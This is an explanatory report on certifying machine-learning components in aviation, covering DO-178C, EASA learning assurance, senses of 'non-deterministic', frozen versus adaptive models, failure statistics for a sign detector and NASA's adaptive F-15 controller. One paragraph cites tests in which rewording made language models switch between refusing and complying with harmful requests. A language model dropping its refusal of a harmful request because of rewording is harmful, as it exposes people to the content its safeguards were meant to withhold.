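# Certifiability and flexibility when learned software is made deterministic

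## What certification asks of software and how a learned component differs

Certification is a regulator's formal acceptance that a product meets its safety requirements, based on evidence from the developer. Airliners need it before they carry passengers, and many medical devices need something like it before they reach patients. For software, that evidence has long rested on the assumption that engineers wrote every instruction for a reason they can state, and that the program will behave in service as it did in testing.

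A learned component fits that assumption badly. It is any part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the hardware and software that run it. No engineer writes its internal rules. Some learned components also keep changing in use, choose between actions at random, or compute slightly different results from run to run. Developers who want approval therefore often first convert them into a largely deterministic form, which gives the same output whenever the input and any stored state are the same. This tends to make them easier to certify, but it can also remove some of the flexibility that made learning attractive. Engineers disagree about how much of the conversion is necessary.

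Aviation shows the problem clearly because its certification process is among the strictest of any industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies in the EU, and they largely share technical standards.

### Grading the hazard

Engineers first list a system's failure conditions, the ways it could stop working or work wrongly, and grade each by the harm it could do. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular on large airliners, sets a limit for each grade on how often such a failure may happen, averaged over all the hours that aircraft of the type will fly.

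| Severity | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour, in order of magnitude | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people; an overloaded crew | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ | D |
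| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

The design assurance level in the last column sets how rigorously the developer must work. It is assigned to the function, regardless of the technology that performs it. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a neural network that uses a lamp's electrical behaviour to identify which lamp is plugged into an aircraft computer. The system is level D when used for cabin lighting and level A when used for emergency lighting.

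### Probability for hardware, rigour for software

The ceilings in the table are quantitative safety objectives. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), engineers have so far divided these objectives among parts, and checked them, only for hardware. A pump wears out, and its manufacturer can count how often pumps fail. Software does not wear out, but a coding mistake is present from delivery and causes a failure whenever the triggering input arrives. Aviation's software guidelines therefore deliberately omit failure probability and concentrate on finding mistakes.

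Testing alone would not find them all. The FAA's circular notes that exhaustive tests may be enough for a simple device, but for a complex one, either nobody can list every state the system might enter or there would be too many tests to run. Flying could not demonstrate the level A figure either, because a fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to log a billion hours.

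Development assurance takes the place of exhaustive testing. It is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The usual standard for airborne software is called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable way to comply, "but not the only means". Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, counts 71 objectives that a developer must meet at level A, 69 at level B and 62 at level C. The number that require independence, meaning that nobody signs off their own work, falls much faster, from 33 to 21 to 8.

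The core of the standard is traceability. For an altitude alert, a system requirement might call for a warning when the aircraft comes within 1,000 feet of the altitude the pilot selected. Software engineers turn that into a high-level requirement, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from (which two values to subtract, how often, and what to do if a sensor sends nothing), and then into source code. A reviewer can follow the records from any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

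Tests come from the requirements too. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for its own engineers, lists normal-range test cases and robustness test cases, which cover abnormal inputs and conditions. Structural coverage analysis then shows which parts of the code those tests exercised. Unexercised code indicates that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there.

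Engineers draw the whole process as a V. They work down the left side, refining requirements from the aircraft to the system to the individual item of software or hardware. They then work up the right side, verifying the item, the system and finally the aircraft against the requirements at the same level on the left.

### How a learned component comes about

A machine-learning model is a mathematical formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In a neural network, most parameters are weights, which set how strongly each simple unit influences the next. Engineers choose the general shape of the formula, and a learning algorithm then sets the parameters by working through examples.

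Pai's running example is an aid for taxiing aircraft, in which a camera and a neural network look for No Entry signs and warn the crew. To build such a detector by supervised learning, engineers collect images and label each one with the right answer. They need three sets of data, which *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace Systems* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines by their use. Engineers use training data to build the model, validation data to help tune it, and test data to judge the finished result. They then implement the model in the aircraft's hardware and software, where it computes outputs from new inputs, a process called inference. A fixed model keeps the same parameters in service, while an adaptive model's parameters continue to change.

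The detector is useful only if it generalises, that is, performs correctly on inputs not in the training data. No two camera images of a taxiway are identical, so nearly every image it processes in service will be new. Developers therefore have to state an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the component is approved to work. For a camera, this could include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration.

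Pai puts the difficulty in mathematical form. Let *f* be the trained model and *g* the true relation between inputs and correct answers, which nobody knows in full. The model's probability of failure is the total probability of all the inputs it gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over every input x for which f(x) ≠ g(x)

A fixed model is deterministic in Pai's sense, since an identical input always produces an identical response. Its errors are therefore repeatable, but not necessarily rare. The probability of failure also depends on how often each input occurs. For example, a detector that fails only when low sun strikes wet tarmac will have different failure rates at a desert airport and a northern coastal one, even though its parameters are the same.

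A learned component can have a failure rate, which conventional software approval did not require. Pai expects regulators to require both a design assurance level and a quantitative objective for such components, and calculates the objective for the sign detector. Loss of the warning is classed as a minor hazard, which allows a rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier analysis of the system had allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the detector misses. Assuming that an average flight lasts four hours and passes two signs halves the target to 2 × 10⁻⁴. These are modest targets for a minor hazard, and the method does not make a level A target any easier to demonstrate.

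### Where the trace breaks

Training breaks the chain of records that DO-178C depends on. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, engineers can still write requirements for the aircraft, the system and the learned component as a whole. Normally they would then derive more detailed requirements and show that these cover the level above. With a trained network they cannot, because "the lower-level requirements are the learned AI implementation". No written requirement justifies an individual weight of, say, 0.037. Conventional methods still work for the code that multiplies the weights, but that code can be traced only as far as the definition of the network.

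Coverage analysis also fails for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. A certifier therefore learns almost nothing from full coverage of a network, whereas full coverage of ordinary code is hard to reach and informative.

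Both regulators have settled on this view. In a paper for a September meeting of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) again said that learned behaviour is difficult to describe fully by passing requirements down from level to level. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) attribute the gaps in existing standards to a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

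### From the V to the W

If a component's behaviour comes from data, the data and the training need the scrutiny that requirements and code used to get. Learning assurance is based on this idea, and EASA sets it out in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). The developer must show that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, and that the component generalises well enough and works reliably under foreseeable conditions.

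EASA draws the process as a W, and the international draft standard for aviation machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, uses a similar shape. The first descent runs from the component's requirements through data collection and preparation to training. The first ascent checks the trained model against its requirements. The second descent converts the model to run on the aircraft's computers, which are much smaller than those used for training. This conversion can alter the model's behaviour, so the second ascent verifies the converted model in place before rejoining ordinary system testing. Parts of the system that contain no learning follow the usual V in parallel.

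Developers must also record where the data came from, how people labelled it, and whether it represents the operational design domain. Training, validation and test sets must be separate and independent, although EASA may tolerate some overlap in low-criticality uses. Explanations of how the model produces its results serve as further evidence.

None of this yet applies to the most critical functions. EASA says it will at first accept supervised learning only at level C and below. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition of ED-324 covers levels C and D, with no agreement on A or B. They gave mid-2026 as the publication date, but in June 2026 the annual report of EUROCAE, the European body that co-writes the standard, still listed it as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). The same month, EASA (2026) released for comment a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which extends the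 guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and to more autonomous systems.

The FAA has instead approached the problem through individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function, and agreed with the FAA on how to show compliance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA also thinks ED-324 focuses too much on the development process and too little on measuring the finished model. Although the FAA has approved software by its development process for decades, this objection suggests that, for learned components, it wants evidence closer to the kind it expects for hardware.

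### The case for removing non-determinism

The argument for making learned software deterministic before certification has four premises.

1. Approval needs evidence that behaviour in service will match behaviour under test.
2. Non-deterministic behaviour defeats that evidence.
3. So non-determinism must be removed.
4. Removing it also removes abilities for which learning was chosen.

Most people agree that evidence from testing must still hold in service, but what makes it hold is an open question. Pai's analysis shows that a perfectly repeatable model can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, so repeatability alone is not enough.

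The claim that non-determinism defeats the evidence is disputed, partly because engineers use the word to mean several things. The FAA's roadmap refers to "the stochastic nature of AI", while Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs of a trained model as "neither random nor unpredictable". Another objection is that certifiers already accept hardware that fails at random moments, provided that the developer can bound the probability of failure, so randomness alone does not rule out approval. But the comparison with hardware is limited, because a pump's failure rate comes from long records of similar pumps in similar use, and a new network has no such record.

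Even if non-determinism weakens the evidence, developers might contain it rather than remove it. EASA's framework allows for risk that remains when a model's inner workings cannot be fully explained, and expects developers to mitigate that risk by other means. The Overarching Properties, an alternative basis for approval that a working group developed with NASA and the FAA, do not list determinism as a requirement. As Luettig and colleagues describe them, they require that the specified behaviour is the desired behaviour, that the implementation matches the specification, and that anything extra does no unacceptable harm. However, the FAA regards the assurance of models that keep learning in service as a research topic, so a developer who wants approval soon has little choice but to use a model that does not.

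How much is lost by fixing a model's weights depends on why learning was used. Collins chose a network for its altitude adviser because it could replace an algorithm that needed far more computation, and fixing the weights preserves that advantage. If the aim is for the software to improve with experience, some improvement is still possible. The manufacturer can record data in service, retrain the model on the ground and release a new version, at a pace that depends on how quickly it can assure each one. New versions would come too late for a function that has to adapt within a single flight, for instance to a damaged wing.

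## What "non-deterministic" means

Non-deterministic software can give different outputs for the same input and stored state. Engineers apply the word to learned software for several unrelated reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others. For example, freezing a model's weights stops it from learning in service but does not stop it from selecting outputs at random.

### Four sources of variation

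Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and uses the examples in shuffled order, so two runs on the same data normally produce different networks. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes another cause that involves no random numbers. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, makes choices during training about how to run the code fastest, and these can change the result. The work reserves the word "stochastic" for variation that people can analyse with probability theory. A coin toss is stochastic because its odds are known. Nobody has comparable odds for the choices a library makes on a busy processor, so a certifier may find a random draw easier to assess than variation caused by these choices.

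The randomness of training ends before the product ships. A certifier approves one particular network, and how its weights were produced does not affect whether it repeats its answers. The randomness does matter when a developer retrains the network to correct a fault, because the new version may also differ in ways unrelated to the fault. And if the same careful procedure can produce a good network on one run and a worse one on the next, evidence about the procedure cannot replace tests of the result. This supports the FAA's wish for more measurement of the finished model.

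Other components choose at random while in use. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. If it gives probabilities, the system picks its action by a random draw, so an aircraft in the same position may turn left one time and right another.

Variation can also come from the computer that runs the model. Computers round most fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Timing also varies, so a correct steering command may arrive too late to be of much use.

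Finally, an adaptive model's parameters change as it works. After a month in service, it may give a different answer from the one testers recorded for the same input.

### Unpredictable to people

Software can have none of this variation and still surprise the people around it. *Determinism and Autonomy in the National Airspace System (NAS)* (Neidhoefer, Gibson and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of determinism. A system has "ideal determinism" if its outputs repeat exactly when its inputs and initial conditions do. It has "functional determinism" if its outputs repeat whenever the inputs and initial conditions look the same to an observer, whose measurements are never perfect.

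They give the example of a drone that turns right if an obstacle lies at zero degrees or more from its heading, and left otherwise. It meets one obstacle at +0.01° and another at −0.01°, so it turns right the first time and left the second, as its rule requires. An observer who can measure angles only to within a degree sees the drone turn in opposite directions in two encounters that look identical.

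The same thing can happen with several aircraft. Neidhoefer and colleagues simulated five identical vehicles in a symmetrical layout, four of them heading for goals on the far side of a shared crossing point. The vehicles steered by potential fields, a method in which goals attract and obstacles repel. In four runs, with only a little noise added to the starting positions, the vehicles took drastically different paths. A different guidance method produced nearly the same paths despite significant noise, and vehicles that met head-on passed on the right, as the rules of the air require. Four runs cannot show how often such erratic behaviour would occur in real traffic, and a symmetrical layout is especially hard for potential fields because a tiny disturbance determines which way each vehicle goes. But the runs do show that a repeatable algorithm can look random to a nearby pilot.

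This matters because pilots avoid each other partly by predicting each other's moves. A pilot who meets another aircraft head-on and knows that it will turn right can turn right too. If the other aircraft is equally likely to turn left or right and both stay at the same altitude, half of these encounters leave them on a collision course.

A non-deterministic system is not necessarily unpredictable to people. An autopilot that added a random hundredth of a degree to its heading would be non-deterministic, but no nearby pilot would notice.

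### Definitions in two standards

Published definitions do not distinguish between these ideas. *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* (Costello and Adams, 2023) reports on a June 2021 summit about certifying autonomous aircraft for the US Navy. The participants, who came from the armed forces, NASA, the FAA, manufacturers and universities, adopted definitions from F3060-20, the 2020 edition of *Standard Terminology for Aircraft* by the standards organisation ASTM International. The document aims to keep terms consistent across ASTM's light aircraft standards.

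Costello and Adams define a deterministic system as one that follows rules, behaves in a known way under known conditions and has "only one potential output for a defined set of inputs". They define a non-deterministic system as one that relies on observation to influence its output. It has "multiple potential outputs to a single input", and nobody can predict its exact behaviour from the input conditions.

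The second definition combines repeatability with predictability, and its reference to observation excludes very little. A conventional autopilot also relies on observation, since it reads the altitude and adjusts the controls. The summit's test case, an unmanned aircraft that refuels in flight, shows how this can mislead. The aircraft uses a camera and a neural network to find the drogue, the basket at the end of the tanker's hose. Costello and Adams discuss such functions as non-deterministic. But if the network's weights are fixed, the same image should always yield the same position for the drogue, which makes the network deterministic by the definition they quote. The label matters because they also report that current airworthiness criteria generally assume deterministic behaviour.

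NATO uses the word in a different sense. Its *STANAG 4671* sets airworthiness requirements for fixed-wing military drones, mainly those weighing between 150 and 20,000 kilograms. The first edition does not cover "non-deterministic flight", meaning flight whose profile is not determined in advance, or in which the drone's "actions are not predictable to the UAV [unmanned aerial vehicle] crew". Nor does it cover supersonic flight, operation from ships or the release of weapons. National authorities can still approve all of these, but must do so by other means. NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019) keeps the exclusion almost word for word. Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, lists non-deterministic flight among the matters that a drone's certification basis must therefore cover separately.

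NATO's test concerns the flight plan and the crew, regardless of what happens inside the computer. A planner that chooses its own route around a storm, and always chooses the same one in the same weather, is deterministic in the computing sense. Its flight still falls outside the NATO code if the crew cannot foresee the route, and making the software more repeatable would not change that.

### Hard cases

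These definitions classify some common kinds of software differently. The first test in the table is the ASTM wording read literally. The second is ideal determinism, which also takes into account the system's starting state, and the last is predictability to people. All entries assume that the computer's arithmetic repeats exactly.

| Software | Same output for the same present input? | Same output for the same input and stored state? | Predictable to its users? |
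|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed neural network | Yes | Yes | Depends on the task |
| Adaptive controller with a deterministic update rule | No | Yes | Depends on how far it adapts |
| Random sampler with a fixed seed | No | Yes | Usually not |
| Language model that always picks its likeliest word | Yes | Yes | Often not |

A fixed neural network produces the same output whenever it receives the same input, as Pai's analysis makes clear. Pai's sign detector also has no feedback loops, so it keeps no memory of earlier images that could alter its answer. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, treats a trained network as if the same input could produce different outputs, which is wrong when the network is fixed.

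The mistake may come from confusing repeatability with the real difficulty of getting a network to meet its requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* quotes a study for EASA which found that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". A programmer can turn "warn within 1,000 feet of the selected altitude" into a comparison that holds in every case, whereas a trained network meets a requirement such as "detect the sign" in some proportion of cases. The network can fail some of them even if it always gives the same answer to the same input. Loose usage adds to the confusion. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, notes in its glossary that people sometimes use "deterministic" just to mean conventional software, although a frozen model on suitable hardware may be deterministic too.

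An adaptive controller is harder to classify. Many such controllers adjust a weight *w* after each step by a rule like this one, in which *a* sets the speed of learning:

w(t+1) = w(t) + a · (error) · (input)

Suppose the output is the weight times the input, the weight starts at 1, and *a* is 0.1. An input of 2 then gives an output of 2. If the right output is 3, the error is 1 and the weight rises to 1.2. The next time the input is 2, the output is 2.4, and the time after that it is 2.64. None of this is random, so an engineer who resets the weight to 1 and replays the same history will get 2, 2.4 and 2.64 again.

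Read literally, the ASTM wording is too strict. It makes this controller non-deterministic, along with many conventional autopilots, which add up past errors to correct a steady drift. Counting the stored state as part of the input makes the controller deterministic, but testing it is still difficult, because tests with a weight of 1 are evidence about that weight only, and the weight may reach untested values in service. The deterministic rule helps investigators after an incident if the aircraft recorded the inputs and errors that led up to it.

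Random samplers raise a similar issue. Most computers generate "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A collision-avoidance program might use such a number to choose between left and right. If the seed is fixed, testers can rerun a whole flight and see every turn repeat. In service, however, each choice depends on how many numbers the program has drawn since it started, so the same encounter could end in a left turn in the morning and a right turn in the afternoon. Other pilots can predict the turn no better than if the draw were truly random, so a certifier still has to assess every action the program might draw.

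A language model computes a probability for each word that could come next and usually draws one at random. If it always picks the most likely word instead, the same prompt should produce the same text, except when rounding differences change which of two nearly tied words ranks first. Users may still be unable to predict the answer. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites tests in which small changes of syntax made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests, at rates of 5–20%. Each rewording is a new input, so a strictly deterministic model could behave like this too, much like the drone that turns left or right depending on a hundredth of a degree.

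### How a repeatable model fails

A model whose errors repeat exactly can still have a probability of failure, because which input comes next is a matter of chance. Suppose that a model errs on only two kinds of image, which make up 1% and 0.2% of what its camera records. Its failure probability, as Pai defines it, is then 1.2%. The model would repeat these errors every time it saw such images, and running it on a more repeatable computer would not correct them. For a model that answers yes or no, Pai proves that this failure probability equals the generalisation error, the standard measure of how often a model errs on new inputs.

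In Pai's emergency braking example, a safety objective sets a limit on these errors. The target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ allows the detector to fail to confirm a No Entry sign in one taxi operation out of 5,000.

The detector can find each sign in more than one image. At the assumed top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the three seconds the pilot takes to react, and about 20 metres more while braking. Detection has to work from 85 metres away, which leaves a little over a second to detect the sign. The system collects 12 images in its detection window and confirms a sign if the detector finds one in at least 6 of them, in any order, so it gives no warning if the detector misses the sign in seven or more.

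Let *p* be the probability that the detector misses the sign in a single image. If the misses are independent of each other, the probability of no warning is:

P(no warning) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The total is 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai requires a *p* of 0.1, which leaves some margin because the total is then about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A detector that misses the sign in one image out of ten can thus meet a target of one missed sign in 5,000.

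This result depends heavily on independent errors, which a deterministic detector does not provide. Successive images of the same sign are similar, so whatever causes one miss will probably cause the next. In the extreme case of 12 identical images, the detector would miss either all of them or none, so the probability of no warning would be 0.1, or 500 times the limit. The voting rule would work better if errors occurred at random in each image than it does with repeatable errors.

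Pai accepts that the images are not independent, and argues that assuming independence is good enough for setting requirements but not for verifying them. That holds only if developers also count missed signs over whole approaches, using realistic sequences of images, because a miss rate of 0.1 per image does not guarantee the target by itself. By ordinary statistics, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches with no missed signs to support a rate of one in 5,000 with 95% confidence.

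Measuring the rate per image takes a lot of data as well. Pai allows the measured rate to differ from the true one by 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, and accepts a probability of one in a thousand that the difference is larger. A general statistical bound then gives the number of samples:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), with δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.012

The analysis requires at least 26,393 independent images, and halving the permitted difference would quadruple that number. Pai notes that this bound is pessimistic and that other methods might need fewer samples. But the analysis leaves out false alarms and assumes that the camera works normally, so Pai considers the present requirements too optimistic.

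Levy and Perl propose a related kind of statistical evidence for AI regulation in general. They rely on RoMA, a method that makes many small random changes to an input and estimates how often the network's answer becomes wrong. In a comparison on 300-neuron networks for aircraft collision avoidance, RoMA's estimates differed by less than 1% from exactly calculated probabilities. The networks were fixed, so all the randomness came from the changes to the inputs. RoMA assumes that certain confidence scores follow a bell curve, which Levy and Perl acknowledge is not always true.

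### Two British notices

Britain's military aviation regulator has changed how it describes the problem. The Military Aviation Authority's notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (February 2024) called AI technologies "inherently non-deterministic" and therefore required developers to show that AI in propulsion, flight management and flight control was reliable and robust, with fail-safe modes. But the footnote to "non-deterministic" quotes a defence policy statement about the "unpredictability of some AI systems", particularly in new and challenging environments. The footnote does not support the term, because a fixed network can behave badly in a new environment and repeat that behaviour exactly.

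The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), issued in October, drops the phrase. The regulator had by then reviewed guidance from civil and foreign authorities. It now treats AI as conceptually the same as any other way of developing a system, in that the result needs enough evidence of the right type. It says the main differences from ordinary software are in the low-level requirements and their verification. For early applications, it recommends suitable training methods, such as supervised learning on large, high-quality datasets, to produce models that "then remain fixed" and work within a defined operational design domain. It warns that adaptive systems with safety-related functions would be much harder to certify.

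In the later notice, the regulator also rejects testing alone as a way to ensure that a fixed model is safe. It considers it infeasible to use "deterministic testing" to verify that AI performs correctly in all foreseeable operating conditions, as it is for complex conventional software and programmable hardware. Such testing also cannot replace development assurance. Developers should accept that the AI may behave anomalously, and they should limit the consequences.

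This account is more useful than the earlier one because a developer can choose whether a model learns in service but could do nothing about an "inherent" property. The old concern remains, since the Military Aviation Authority still cites "the unpredictability of the AI involved" as a reason a developer might be unable to show compliance. That is consistent with recommending fixed models, because fixing the weights does not make a model's answer to a new input easier to foresee.

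### What determinism gives a certifier

The clearest benefit of determinism is that testers need to test each combination of input and stored state only once, because the component will respond the same way every time. A component that chooses at random might take a dangerous action once in every thousand times it receives a certain input. It would pass a single test of that input 99.9% of the time, and testers would need about 3,000 repetitions without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a thousand.

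Determinism also makes faults easier to find. After an incident, engineers can feed the recorded inputs into the same software on the ground, reproduce the failure and trace the calculation that led to it. After making a correction, they can rerun the old tests and know that any new result comes from the change. With a non-deterministic component, a failure that does not reappear may have been fixed or may still recur by chance. These benefits require the stored state as well as the inputs, so an adaptive controller needs a much fuller recording than a fixed network does.

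Determinism provides no guarantee for inputs that nobody has tested, and nearly all the images a camera could produce are untested. A greyscale image 100 pixels square, with 256 levels of brightness, can take more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ forms. Levy and Perl argue that no finite set of tests can guarantee how a neural network will behave across all the conditions of real use, and contrast this with "deterministic code", which engineers can validate systematically against its requirements. They are right about networks, but a fixed network is also deterministic, so determinism is not what separates networks from conventional code.

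Engineers can read the altitude alert's code and see that it compares two numbers and changes its behaviour at 1,000 feet. They can therefore learn a great deal about how it behaves at every altitude in between by testing just above and below that figure and at a few other points. They have no comparable list of the places where a network's behaviour changes. A correct answer at one level of brightness does not show that the answer at the next level will be correct, however many times they repeat the test. Statistical sampling can fill part of this gap by estimating how often the network will be wrong, but the estimate holds only while the inputs in service resemble those in the sample.

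## Stopping a model from learning in service

Learning in service is the easiest source of variation to remove, because the developer can leave it out. Engineers train the model on the ground, choose a version that performs well, and install it where the aircraft's software can read but not alter it. Every aircraft then runs the same model that the testers examined. To improve it later, engineers retrain it on the ground and seek approval for the new version. Preventing learning in service is the most common way to make a learned component more deterministic, and aviation regulators now treat it as the normal route to approval.

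### What the developer has to fix

A model's output depends on more than its weights. Suppose a sign detector gives each image a score and reports a sign when the score exceeds 0.5. Lowering that threshold to 0.4 makes the detector report more signs, both correctly and incorrectly, without changing the weights. Changing how the software crops or brightens the image before the network receives it can affect the output just as much.

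Some networks also contain numbers that change without any deliberate learning. Many image networks use batch normalisation, a step that rescales signals inside the network. During training, the software updates running averages for this step with each group of images. Engineers must switch the network to a different mode before release, or these averages will keep changing in service. Comparing every stored number before and after a test flight would reveal the mistake.

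Developers prevent such changes through configuration control. They give each approved version an identifier, record everything that went into it, and allow no alteration without review. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's approach, an auditor should be able to use the records to trace a version from the raw data through the training runs to the delivered model. If the developer changes the computer that runs the model, the earlier approval does not carry over automatically, and an impact analysis must show which parts of the evidence need redoing.

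A model with fixed parameters can still have a memory. Some networks keep a summary of recent inputs and use it to interpret the next one, so the same input can produce different outputs at different points in a flight. Testers therefore have to cover sequences of inputs, but the rule that turns each sequence into an output stays the same.

### Learned and learning AI

The FAA calls a model "learned AI" if its algorithm stays fixed under the designer's direct control, and "learning AI" if the algorithm adapts in its operating environment. The agency avoided the more common terms "offline" and "online" learning because readers might take "online" to mean connected to the internet.

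The FAA distinguishes learned models from learning models mainly because a learning model becomes a new version with every update, and the agency considers it impossible to qualify each one. If 100 aircraft learned separately, the fleet could contain 100 different models by the end of its first day. The developer would therefore have to show that the learning process itself is safe, whatever the model goes on to learn. A learned model can go through safety assurance once, as part of the aircraft's design, before anyone relies on it.

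The FAA also warns that learning can make a system worse. The system may pick up inaccurate information, or draw a lesson from an unusual event and apply it where it does not hold. The agency suggests that such systems may need new regulations, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification.

Responsibility may be another reason, although the FAA does not present it as one. Aviation regulation relies on designers taking responsibility for their designs, and the FAA insists that an AI system cannot be accountable for anything. A designer is harder to hold accountable for behaviour that a model learned on a particular aircraft after delivery.

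These arguments are strongest when a system can change a lot. A controller that adjusts one number between 0.8 and 1.5 is adaptive, but engineers can test it at both ends of that range and at many points in between. They cannot test a network this way if it can rewrite thousands of weights. The FAA's two categories do not distinguish between these cases.

A developer still has duties after freezing a model. The FAA places learned AI under the same continuing safety programme as the rest of the aircraft. If operating conditions move outside the range the developer originally considered, the manufacturer must deal with the effects as it would for conventional equipment.

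### What the European texts cover

EASA's current guidance makes the same distinction. Issue 02 of its concept paper covers offline learning, "where the model is 'frozen' at the time of approval", and excludes online learning. It applies to supervised learning and to unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels. EASA will at first accept unsupervised learning only at level D, because methods for showing that such models generalise are less mature. The paper is guidance rather than law, and EASA can apply it to individual projects.

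Proposed Issue 03 covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August 2026. EASA's announcement does not mention learning in operation, and adding reinforcement learning does not imply it, because engineers can train a policy by trial and error in a simulator, freeze it, and install it like any other fixed model.

Binding rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it wrote in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers data-driven systems, including supervised and unsupervised learning. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, written during EASA's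 September 2026 conference, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

The draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, has also taken longer than planned. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from 1 August to mid-September 2025. The working group writing the standard has scheduled a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027 (EUROCAE, *WG-114*). That report is meant to identify gaps in the standard, so the first edition probably won't answer all the questions of developers who use reinforcement learning.

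A developer can thus find a fairly detailed European route to certification for a fixed model of modest criticality, but EASA's published guidance contains no such route for a model that learns in flight.

### A fixed network at level C

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) describe a system for taxiing aircraft that uses fixed deep neural networks to find and classify airport signs in camera images. They had argued in earlier work that such a system could meet the requirements for level D under existing rules, and they then redesigned it for level C.

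Moving a network from level D to level C is difficult because DO-178C requires developers to verify low-level requirements and measure structural coverage at level C but not at level D. A trained network has no readable low-level requirements and produces meaningless coverage figures, even when its weights are fixed.

Dmitriev and colleagues therefore used two different networks for the same task. Aviation's system-development rules allow designers to develop each part to a lower level than the whole function requires if the parts are independent and combined so that no single error causes the failure. Each network can then meet the less demanding requirements of level D while the complete function meets level C.

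The argument depends on the networks making different mistakes. If each misreads one image in 100 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one image in 10,000. But if half of each network's errors are on images that both misread, they will fail together on about one image in 200. Different designs and training data make shared errors less likely, but glare that hides a sign from one camera-based network may well hide it from the other.

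EASA might not accept this approach. Its concept paper says developers should not reduce the assurance level of items within a machine-learning component, at least until there is more experience with the technology. That appears to rule out building a level C function from two level D networks. The sign reader is a research case study, so it shows how a developer could argue for approval, but not that a regulator would agree.

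This application loses very little from freezing the model. Airport signs follow international conventions and change slowly, so the system has little to learn between updates. Controlling a damaged aircraft is a much harder test of a frozen model.

### Learning to fly a damaged aircraft

NASA studied that problem in its Intelligent Flight Control System programme, using a modified F-15 fighter with canards (small control surfaces ahead of the wings). NASA wanted a controller that could help a pilot keep flying after a failure or battle damage.

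The programme began with networks that engineers trained on the ground, using wind-tunnel data, to estimate how the aircraft would respond to its controls. In the first-generation flights of 2003, the team recorded the networks' outputs but did not use them to move the control surfaces, so it could compare the estimates with the aircraft's real behaviour at little risk.

The second-generation system, which flew from 2005, learned in flight and did affect the controls. It worked in a loop:

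1. A reference model calculated how a healthy aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick.
2. A conventional controller worked out the control-surface movements that should produce this response.
3. The system measured the difference between the intended response and the actual one.
4. A neural network changed its weights to reduce that difference and added a correction to the controller's commands.

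If the aircraft rolled when the pilot asked only for a change of pitch, the resulting error started the correction, and the network did not need to identify what had broken.

The team tested this with failures that the flight computer simulated and could cancel. In one test, the computer froze a stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that control pitch and help control roll. With one stabilator stuck, a command to raise the nose moves only the other, so the aircraft also starts to roll. In another test, the computer altered the canards' movement to make the aircraft less stable.

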